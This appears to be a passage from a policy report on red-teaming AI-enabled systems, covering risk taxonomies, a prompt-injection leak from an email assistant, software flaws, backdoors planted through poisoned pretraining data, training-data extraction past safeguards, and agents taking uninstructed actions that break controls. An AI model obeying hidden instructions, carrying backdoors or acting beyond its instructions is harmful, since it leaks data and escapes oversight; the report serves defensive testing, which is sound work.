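The outline works through eleven controls as examples. Five are already in the moderate set and need extra guidance for AI. One of them is least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access they need. The other six go beyond the moderate set and include a control against the removal of data from the system. NIST also proposes including penetration testing. It recommends scanning for vulnerabilities when a system is first deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

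None of this covers the email assistant yet, because the January outline deals with predictive AI, with two use cases: forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. Generative AI and agents are due in later volumes. NIST planned to release the first drafts for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write that in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not altered its earlier documents.

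### Sorting by attack

The overlays' developers choose controls by starting from a list of attacks in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences that is also due for replacement. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories give a tester much of a threat model, but they don't cover harm that occurs without an attacker.

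OWASP ranks the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection kept first place in the 2026 edition. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which broadly means giving a component more power to act than is safe, come next. The other seven are risks from outside suppliers, tampering with data or models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of context that should stay hidden, flaws in how a system stores and searches embeddings, and careless handling of model output.

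For this edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP, says the ranking matches the incident record most clearly on excessive agency. This check is better than relying on opinion alone, although the record includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The list also mixes causes with effects, since prompt injection is an attack, while disclosure of sensitive information can result from several kinds of failure. OWASP keeps a separate top ten for agents.

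In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) sort risks by the attacker's objective. They divide 19 objectives into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and separately list 25 kinds of harmful content. They place each technique under only one objective, though they acknowledge that a technique often serves several.

Cisco also compares its framework with others on seven points, such as content safety and supply chains, and rates only its own as fully covering all seven. That result isn't surprising, since Cisco sells security products. The comparison also predates OWASP's 2026 list and NIST's draft on agents. But one of its criticisms is easy to confirm, because OWASP's ten risks include misinformation but not hateful content or encouragement of self-harm.

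### One leaked file under six schemes

Suppose an outsider emails an employee and hides an instruction in the message. When the employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the assistant reads the instruction, finds the company's confidential price list and sends it to the outsider.

Now suppose there is no attacker. The employee asks the assistant to send a supplier "the latest figures", meaning delivery figures, and it attaches the price list. The company has lost the same file. The schemes could reasonably place the two events as follows:

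| Scheme | Leak through a hidden instruction | Leak without an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sinha and colleagues | Technical layer by cause, conventional layer by effect | Arguably socio-technical, as an agent acting against its developers' intentions |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | New, model-level risk; the actor is an outsider | Same form, with an ordinary user as the actor |
| Kressel and colleagues | Sensitive information disclosure, under all four elements | Same entry |
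| NIST overlays | No generative AI volume yet; nearest controls are least privilege and preventing data removal | Same controls |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Attack on a deployed system to obtain private data | No place, because nobody attacked |
| OWASP ranking | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency | Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency |

The hidden instruction fits all of OWASP's top three risks. SAFE-AI places it under a single threat but lists eight or nine recommended controls for that threat in each of the four columns. Only three of those controls, including least privilege, appear in every column.

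The schemes differ most on whether they treat the two leaks as the same kind of event. For defenders the leaks are nearly the same, because denying the assistant access to the price list stops it from causing either one. Grouping by effect, as Kressel and colleagues do here, therefore makes sense for choosing safeguards. But the leaks require different tests. To find the first, the red team has to write hostile emails and place them in a test mailbox, while the second calls for ordinary, somewhat ambiguous requests with no hostile text. The price list could also leak because the search service runs an outdated library, which a vulnerability scan might reveal but either of these tests would be unlikely to.

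### What a tester needs from a category

A category is useful to a red team if it points to a test method, the skill required, and a measure of success. "Sensitive information disclosure" points to none of these, because its causes range from a bad library to a vague request. "Hidden instructions in received email" is much more useful. The team tests for it by planting such messages where the assistant will read them, which requires somebody who understands both language models and the application's permissions. An attempt succeeds if, for example, the assistant sends a price list to an outside address, so the team can report an attack success rate.

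Choosing what to measure deserves as much care as choosing a method. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak researchers pursue small gains in attack success rate and neglect what would happen after a successful attack, or whether a web search would have produced the same material. For the email assistant, a test that counts how often the model agrees to a hidden request could give a high figure even if the system's ordinary code then blocks every message to an unknown address.

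The layers of Sinha and colleagues come closest to meeting these needs because each includes advice for red teams. But the outer layer is too broad. A psychologist who can judge a chatbot's answer to a grieving user has no particular skill in catching an agent that deletes files without being asked. The technical layer is also too broad, though less so. A team can test a model on its own for adversarial examples, but it also needs the model's tools and permissions to test whether a hidden instruction can send a file out of the company.

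### Choosing a method and a tool

An article from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains how to match risks with methods. It starts with the example of a bank that hires a red team to test its vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it is worried about someone talking an employee into opening the vault, it gives the team personnel files. Lockpicks would hinder the second test because they'd look suspicious if anyone noticed them. A team equipped for the wrong threat may find nothing, and the bank will then feel safer than it is.

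In an AI red-teaming exercise, the threat model determines which tests are in scope and which outputs count as harmful. In one of CSET's examples, which closely resembles the email assistant, the system can read, write and send email and can reach private company data. The attackers know something about how it works, and its weakness is that it follows hidden instructions. Another example is a general chatbot that gives false legal advice. Its users are members of the public who mean no harm, and the damage comes when they act on the advice and a court penalises them. Both systems could use the same language model, but hostile emails would be useless for testing the chatbot, and testers need some knowledge of law to judge its answers.

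CSET adds that every testing tool has a threat model built into it. The formats a tool accepts, the data that comes with it, its degree of automation and its interface all limit which attackers it can imitate and who can operate it. A tool that sends prompt injections to an office assistant doesn't fully measure the danger that the assistant will destroy company infrastructure on its own, because that danger involves well-meaning users rather than attackers, and a different kind of harm.

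The rule works best for eliminating unsuitable methods. A threat model narrows the choice, but budget, access and skills also matter, and CSET's own checklist for choosing a tool covers several of these.

CSET's researcher then looked at 23 red-teaming resources, found through contacts among practitioners. Eighteen could run tests directly against a target system. The other five could only assist testers, for example by generating prompts. This was a convenience sample, so the counts don't describe the whole market.

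The tools that can run tests fall between two extremes. At one end are fixed benchmarks, which may also calculate an attack success rate. CSET's example is NVIDIA's Garak, which has a threat model centred on prompt injection. Benchmarks are convenient and can run many tests at once, but they may miss failures that develop over a long conversation, and they don't cover new attacks until a developer adds them. Many existing tools have no active developer.

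Adaptable test harnesses, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, are at the other end. A harness provides the tools to run evaluations on many kinds of AI system, and the red team adds its own test data and code. For the email assistant, a company might run a benchmark after every model update to see whether anything has become worse. It would need a harness, or something similar, to connect the real assistant to a mailbox of invented messages and check what leaves the mailbox.

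Using a harness requires programming skill, and CSET warns that teams without it may be limited to the threat models that the tool's developers provided. This is a particular problem when testing for harm to users, because the best testers may be clinicians or lawyers. More than half of the evaluation tools used an AI model to score the answers. CSET found no tool with explicit support for human scoring in the test process, and no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the scores were. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that model-based scoring works well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, so the lack of support for human scoring is a bigger problem in those fields.

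### Five categories and their methods

This report sorts the risks into five categories, based on the three layers described by Sinha and colleagues. It keeps the conventional security layer as one category, ordinary software flaws, and splits each of the two outer layers in two. The technical layer becomes weaknesses inside the model and hidden instructions to components that can act. The socio-technical layer becomes harm to people from what a component says or decides, and agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker. These categories are meant to make the report easier to read and are not a published standard. Some cases will belong in two categories, because a hidden instruction also exploits a weakness inside the model.

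Some of the matches have stronger evidence than others. Testers have used penetration testing to find ordinary flaws for decades. Most of the other matches have at least a published case from Bullwinkel and colleagues. In one case, testers sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images. The match for agents that exceed their instructions has the weakest support. Sinha and colleagues thought in 2025 that such systems then posed very little risk, and they offered insider threats only as a parallel.

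Official concern has grown since then. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions. Testers can use this as a definition of failure, but the guidance is about handling incidents and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks. The closest it comes to a test method is advising them to validate the monitors that watch for unexpected activity.

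| Category | Matched methods | Skill | Measure of success | Published source of the match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary software flaws | Vulnerability scanning, penetration testing | Application security | A reproducible break-in or a confirmed flaw | NIST; Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| Weaknesses inside the model | Repeated automated attacks, randomised tests, searches for rare failures | Machine learning | Attack success rate over many attempts | Sinha and colleagues; Bullwinkel and colleagues |
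| Hidden instructions and components that can act | Hostile text planted in what the system reads, with its tools and permissions connected | Machine learning and application security | Share of attempts that end in the forbidden action | Bullwinkel and colleagues; CSET |
| Harm to people from what a component says or decides | Conversations in the role of ordinary users, repeated prompts with human labelling, expert review | Knowledge of the subject and of the people affected | Rate of harmful answers under written guidelines | Bullwinkel and colleagues; Sinha and colleagues |
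| Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker | Ordinary tasks under varying conditions, threat models borrowed from insider threats, tests of the monitors | Agent engineering and security monitoring | Number of uninstructed actions that break a control, and the share that monitors catch | Sinha and colleagues; CSET; NIST, NSA and CISA |

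## Ordinary software flaws in systems that contain AI

Many flaws in AI-enabled systems would be flaws in any software, such as an outdated library, a missing permission check or a password left in the code. An AI component can make these flaws more numerous, easier to reach or more damaging in three main ways. It brings in extra libraries and services, which have flaws of their own. It gives attackers more to steal, including model weights, training data and conversation logs. And it often has wide permissions, so the same flaw gives an attacker access to more than it did before.

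Van Tuyl (2026) says in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* that testers at the security firm SpecterOps mostly find old mistakes in new forms. This doesn't establish how much risk AI adds, because some of those mistakes would have existed without it.

### Extra libraries and services

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test of a generative AI application that processed video using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source library for handling video and audio. The red team scanned the services behind the application, then built and uploaded a malicious video file. The file exploited a flaw called server-side request forgery, which let it make the server send requests to internal resources that an outsider couldn't reach directly. The application's response contained details of those resources, and an attacker could have used the flaw to gain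 higher privileges inside the system. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without access to network resources, which limits the damage if the new version has a similar flaw.

AI adds very little to this risk compared with the same video service without AI, because that service would also need a library to open uploaded files. But if the company started accepting video only because a model could now summarise it, the AI feature accounts for the whole risk.

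*AI risk and resilience* (March 2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a similar flaw. In several client tests, a chatbot feature such as an order-number lookup was open to database injection, meaning that the software passed users' text to a database in a way that let it run as a command. The testers used the flaw to retrieve records from the order system. A plain web form can have the same flaw, but the chatbot adds risk if the company already had a secure form and then built a second, insecure way to reach the same records.

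AI products also have their own supply chain. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes malware that attackers disguised as helpful add-ons for OpenClaw agents. In another case, an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. A worm then infected about 100 internal code repositories at the developer's company. Developers install poisoned packages without AI too, so the assistant added risk only to the extent that its recommendation made installation more likely.

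### Chatbot replies that leak through their length

A chatbot usually sends its reply in tokens (words or parts of words) as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text of each token but not its size. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) showed that an eavesdropper, for example on the same Wi-Fi network, could work out the token lengths from the sizes of the encrypted messages. They then trained two language models to turn these lengths back into sentences. One guessed the opening of a reply, and the other guessed each later sentence using the one before it. Of the 16 services they examined, 11 had the leak and three more possibly did.

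In a test on 10,000 replies from GPT-4, the method revealed the topic of 55% of opening sentences and reconstructed 29% of them very accurately. The paper's summary presents these figures as if they applied to entire replies, but the figures for entire replies were 38% and about 5%. On traffic captured from real services, the method revealed the topic of 30–53% of opening sentences from browser products, but only 18% of those from OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs.

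The definition of success was also generous. A sentence about alcohol harming "liver function" came out as one about it harming "sleep patterns", and this counted as a success. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health, which is private, but couldn't rely on the details.

Bullwinkel and colleagues class this leak as an existing kind of security risk, because it does not come from a weakness in the model and only safer transmission can fix it. Developers can add random padding to each message, as the internet company Cloudflare did after the 2024 findings, or send tokens in groups.

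Neither remedy stops the leak completely. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify a conversation's topic from the sizes and timing of its encrypted messages, even when the provider grouped tokens. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the models, where a perfect score is 100%. On one Microsoft-hosted model, padding reduced the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. *NetEcho* (2025) describes six such leaks across seven common ways of deploying a chatbot.

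In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or project that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering on 17 models without any false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic. They advise reading this projection conservatively, and their 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to establish it. A classifier that raised no false alarms on those questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000, which would mean two or three false alarms for every conversation about money laundering.

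The researchers told the providers about the problem in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while some other providers had declined or hadn't answered. All the test results predate these fixes.

The AI adds nearly all of the email assistant's remaining risk, because the same email program without AI doesn't stream written answers. A chatbot adds less risk if the user would otherwise have typed the question into a search engine, because search users were already exposed to some eavesdropping. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2019 study that inferred search queries from encrypted traffic, which was possible because autocomplete sent one packet for every character typed.

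### More to steal

Model weights and datasets are files, and a stolen password or a badly configured storage service can expose them like any other file. Attackers can sometimes extract training data by querying a model, but they don't need to if they can get the dataset itself. Someone who steals the weights can study the model without restrictions, and the owner can't correct flaws in the stolen copy.

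The September Mandiant report describes numerous incidents in March 2026 in which a group it calls UNC6780 compromised software supply chains. The group stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services.

Many companies have fewer AI assets than they think. In one case from Mandiant's March report, an organisation's leaders told their security team to prepare for model theft and poisoned training data. Their application only sent requests to another company's model, so it contained no model to steal and no training data to poison. Developers at another organisation made a much simpler mistake by saving chatbot conversations in the browser's history, where an attacker could steal or alter them from the user's computer without breaking into any server.

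The marginal risk depends on whether the stolen material existed before the AI component did. Software without AI has no model weights, so the whole risk of their theft counts as marginal risk. The email assistant's searchable index mostly duplicates messages that a thief could already steal from the mail server. Suppose, for illustration, that the theft of all the company's mail would cost $1 million and that the mail server has a 2% chance of such a theft each year. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. If the index adds one percentage point to that chance, the expected loss rises to $30,000. The marginal risk is therefore $10,000 a year, even though the theft of the mail in the index would cost $1 million. Conversation logs fall in between, because they repeat some existing documents but also record what employees asked, which may itself be sensitive.

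### Wider permissions behind an old flaw

A useful assistant needs access to other systems. Van Tuyl describes the typical corporate chatbot as a front end to a chain of identities, permissions and tokens, which are digital keys that let one service act inside another. In his example, the Salesloft Drift incident, attackers got into one environment, stole credentials and used a chatbot's access to reach other business systems and sensitive data. The break-in followed a familiar pattern, but the chatbot's connections gave the attackers much wider access.

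Mandiant's testers found server-side request forgery, the same kind of flaw as in Microsoft's video case, in a tool that a chatbot used. The flaw let them recover the key that an agent used to look up sensitive service tickets. A company can estimate how much risk the AI component added by asking what the flaw would have exposed without that component. If the tool would have existed anyway but without that key, the added risk is the exposure of the service tickets.

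Mandiant also warns that language models expose old mistakes in access settings by making internal files easy to search. For example, a company may have left its salary list open to all staff years ago, in a folder nobody visited. Staff are much more likely to read the list if an assistant can find it in seconds.

A flaw in a platform for building agents is a greater risk, because it can affect many customers' products. Dialogflow CX is a Google service for building customer service chatbots, including ones for banks and healthcare, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how someone with permission to edit one chatbot could take control of others in the same project, because chatbots that used a certain programming feature shared one environment for running code. The attacker could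 then read customers' conversations and make the chatbots ask for passwords. The technique did not touch the model, according to The Hacker News (2026). Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Varonis knows of no attack that used it.

Two other flaws in Dialogflow CX were similar. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how a developer with rights over one chatbot could gain rights over a whole project. Google fixed that flaw in February 2025. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764*, the other was a missing authorisation check that could have let a user take over a project, and Google patched it on 15 March 2026. Three such flaws in one product suggest a weakness in how it was designed to separate a chatbot from its project.

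Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related problem in Vertex AI, Google's platform for deploying agents. A malicious agent could expose the credentials of the Google service account behind it. VPNCentral's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* reports that these credentials gave read access to data in the customer's cloud storage. Google later changed how developers deploy agents and recommended narrower permissions.

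Any cloud service can have weak isolation or generous default permissions, so AI doesn't account for all the risk in these cases. In the Dialogflow case, the attacker also needed an account with editing rights, which already allows some damage. AI added the content of the conversations and a chatbot that customers might trust with a password.

### Whether AI systems have more severe flaws

Two companies that sell penetration tests report higher rates of serious findings in AI systems. In its *2026 Hack Report* (2026), CyberCX says that half of its 2025 tests of AI systems and tools uncovered severe findings, about double the rate for its standard web application tests. The report draws on more than 7,500 engagements of all kinds over three years. Cobalt says in a press release, published as TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), that 32% of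 its findings in AI systems were high risk, compared with 12% in its whole dataset.

These figures suggest that AI products need testing, but they don't measure how much risk the AI adds. A severe finding in an AI product could be a prompt injection rather than an ordinary flaw. AI products also tend to be newer, and CyberCX says that organisations are adopting them faster than they can secure them. Software without AI might do just as badly if a company rushed it out. A fairer comparison would use equally new products from similar companies and count ordinary flaws separately.

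### Testing for ordinary flaws

Penetration testing and cyber red teaming suit this category because they already cover the ordinary parts of a system, which many AI red teams seem to skip. Sinha and colleagues summarise a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning before the engagement, scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software, and none of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. Published papers may not reflect commercial practice, since Mandiant's testers attack both ordinary software and AI components. Still, a company that hires a red team should ask which parts of the product it will test.

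Red teams begin by agreeing rules of engagement with the host organisation. These set out the scope, the threat model, what the testers must not do, and how they will disclose what they find. They should also give the testers legal protection if they act in good faith. For the email assistant, the rules might require a mailbox of invented messages and forbid any email to real customers. The rules should also keep testers within suppliers' boundaries, because a company can't authorise an attack on servers that belong to its model provider. Varonis restricted its Dialogflow research to its own cloud environment.

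This is also the stage for valuing the AI assets. Their value depends first on whether the company trains models, connects someone else's model to its own data, or uses a finished product. A company that trains models may want to spend most of its effort protecting weights and training data. The makers of the email assistant would do better to focus on the index, the conversation logs and the keys to other services.

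Next, the testers map the system by listing its servers, libraries, data stores and accounts. Mandiant found that organisations generally had no register of their AI applications and often no list of the software components inside them, so this step can take longer with AI. Van Tuyl recommends asking which identity the component has, what it can read and do, and what would happen if someone abused that access.

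After mapping the system, red teams scan it with automated tools that look for software with known vulnerabilities and for common configuration mistakes. An up-to-date scanner would probably have flagged the old copy of FFmpeg. Cyber red teams start with these easy flaws because attackers do too. But Mandiant warns that standard scanners often miss AI-specific software, so a clean result is less reassuring than usual.

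The testers then try to exploit the flaws they have found, within the agreed limits. They aim to show that a flaw matters without causing the full damage. In the video case, the response contained details of internal resources, which was enough to show that the flaw mattered. If testers can reach a flaw only through a chatbot, they will need several attempts, and Van Tuyl advises them to record inputs and outputs carefully. They have to test the whole system for attacks that combine an ordinary flaw with prompt injection.

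In their report, the testers demonstrate each flaw and explain how serious it is. They should also say what the company's monitoring missed. In the Dialogflow case, for example, the customer's logs did not record the attacker's change to the shared environment. The host works with the testers on a fix. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, the rules of engagement should already specify who will notify the supplier. Google took about seven months to fix the Dialogflow flaw completely. A customer who learns of such a flaw early may have to restrict permissions or switch off a feature until it is fixed.

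Finally, the testers repeat the attack on the repaired system. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of testing and repair, partly because a fix can introduce new risks. A retest usually gives a clear result for an ordinary flaw, since testers can check whether the malicious video still reaches the internal server. But padding makes the message-length leak harder to exploit without preventing it, so testers have to measure how much an eavesdropper can still learn.

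## Weaknesses inside the model

A spam filter learns from old messages which patterns tend to appear in spam. If a scammer finds wording that the filter classifies as an ordinary newsletter, the flaw is in what the model has learned, and programmers may find no mistake in its code. Changing the surrounding code can't remove such a flaw, but it can limit the damage.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, still the latest final edition, sorts attacks on models by whether they affect availability, integrity or privacy. It uses "privacy" where security specialists would normally say confidentiality, and it includes the secrecy of the model itself. Five types of attack matter most for a component inside a product:

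| Type of attack | What the attacker does | Property at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Adds or changes examples in the training data | Integrity, or availability if the model becomes useless |
| Training data extraction | Gets the model to reproduce material it learned from | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Confidentiality |
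| Model extraction | Learns a model's design or weights by sending it queries | Confidentiality |

These weaknesses don't always make software with AI riskier overall than the same software without it. Spammers also get past filters that use hand-written rules, and a learned filter may stop more spam overall even though it can be evaded. But software without a model has no training data to poison or recover.

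### Altered inputs

Researchers showed in 2004 that they could evade learned spam filters, and later found the same weakness in models for images, speech and video. An attacker can make an image model fail with a change too small for a person to notice, or with a physical object. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that caused face recognition errors, and stickers that made a model misclassify road signs.

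An attacker can attack a model without seeing inside it. Some recent methods use only the model's answers, typically fewer than 1,000 of them. An attacker can also train a stand-in model, develop an attack on it, and try that attack on the real target. Researchers used this approach to get past Proofpoint's email protection system.

Criminals have used cruder methods on a large scale. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Many came from people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Some of these tricks might have fooled a human clerk too, so the count doesn't measure how much risk the face recognition added.

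### Poisoned training data

Poisoning can make a model generally worse. In an early experiment on spam filters, researchers filled spam messages with words from legitimate mail. A filter that learned from these messages blocked legitimate mail, which is a loss of availability. Attackers later sent millions of emails to Gmail's spam filter, trying to corrupt what it learned so that other malicious messages would get through.

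A backdoor is hard to notice because the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker might plant a backdoor without breaking into anything.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection, even though the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier research had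 assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

A backdoor can do more harm than making a model produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text for the first stage of training and used only clean data for the later stages that turned the model into an agent. They counted a test prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. When the trigger was ordinary text that could already be on the victim's computer, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. With a rare string that the attacker had to plant, the larger model's figure was only 10.5%.

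At the 0.1% rate, Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times as many as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained. The attack on Hu and colleagues' largest model still sometimes worked at a rate of one poisoned token in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents.

It is unclear how well later training removes backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested survived all the clean training that followed it. A company that buys a model and tunes it on its own documents shouldn't assume that tuning will remove any poison already in the model.

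Ordinary tests wouldn't find the backdoor either. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, against 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

### Recovering training data

A model can memorise parts of its training text, storing them in its weights. Extraction is one way to detect this. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that if a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage, that passage must be encoded in the model. Deleting the original file from the company's servers won't remove the passage from the model.

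*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four commercial models would reproduce the text of books. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. In single runs on the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two.

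Harry Potter is probably an extreme case, since the web contains many copies and quotations of it. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. The risk is lower for an email assistant that uses a rented model, because the model never trained on the company's mail and can't have memorised it. If the company tunes a model on its own messages, that model could memorise them.

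Membership inference reveals less, only whether a particular record was in the training data, but even that can be sensitive. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was included learns that person's diagnosis.

The attack works poorly on large language models. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a record from the training data than to one from outside it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known attacks. Its AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 under normal training conditions. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares text that a model had already been trained on with text from the same collection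 that it hadn't yet been trained on. None of the attacks in the benchmark had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared training text with text written after the model was trained, so the attack could succeed simply by telling old text from new.

Membership inference works better when a model is trained on the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A company that repeatedly trains a model on a small set of sensitive records should therefore worry more than the general results suggest. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a good result on one test is no evidence about the other.

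### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can train their own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Developers also use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation doesn't require an exact copy of the better model. Recovering a model's exact weights from its answers is impossible, according to research that NIST cites, and even building an exact functional equivalent is computationally prohibitive in general.

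Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude through over 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer might also reach, so a limit on each account would do little to stop such a campaign. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies names the same three, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It lists variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets, as well as Claude.

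In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. With such a cut, a campaign that would otherwise collect 16 million exchanges would still collect between 160,000 and 1.6 million.

This loss falls mainly on the model's developer. A company that rents a model for its email assistant has little of its own to lose, unless it has paid to tune the model for a special purpose. But attackers can also practise on a good copy, and the attacks they develop may work on the original.

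### Testing with and without access to the internals

NIST classifies tests by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the testers have full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box test, they have little or no such knowledge and can only send inputs and read the answers. In a gray-box test, they have partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

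The makers of the email assistant can usually run only black-box tests on a rented model, but they could run white-box tests on a spam filter they trained themselves, because they would have its weights. Testers can use the weights to compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the model's output. With gradients, they can search efficiently for inputs that cause errors.

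Red teams can automate probing with or without access to the model's weights. In one common setup, one model writes attacks, the target responds, and another model judges whether each attack succeeded. The results guide the next attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source tool for automated testing, because the company's products had become too numerous to test by hand.

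To test for memorisation, a developer can insert "canaries", invented records that nobody could guess, into the training data and later check whether the model reproduces them. For example, a company tuning a model on its email could plant a few fictitious account numbers and then try to recover them. This measures leakage without exposing anyone's real data.

Probing is much less useful against backdoors. Testers who don't know the trigger could try millions of inputs and never include it. Checking where the training data came from and who could have changed it is likely to be more effective. A company that rents a model has to rely on the supplier to do this.

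### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model can give different answers to the same input, so a single failed attack proves very little. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who can try 50 times will probably succeed, but a red team that makes 50 attempts has about a 36% chance of finding nothing.

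If the red team does find nothing, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. To get this figure, the testers look for the rate at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. They solve (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the results for longer tests are:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2% |
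| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If an attack fails in every attempt, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Ruling out fairly low rates therefore takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, which is the main reason for automating them. Low rates matter if attackers can try often. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 hostile emails would produce about ten successes.

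An attack success rate also means little without the number of attempts. The 92.7% that Hu and colleagues report is for 32 attempts per prompt. If all the prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt would produce it. They use this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They report single-attempt results separately.

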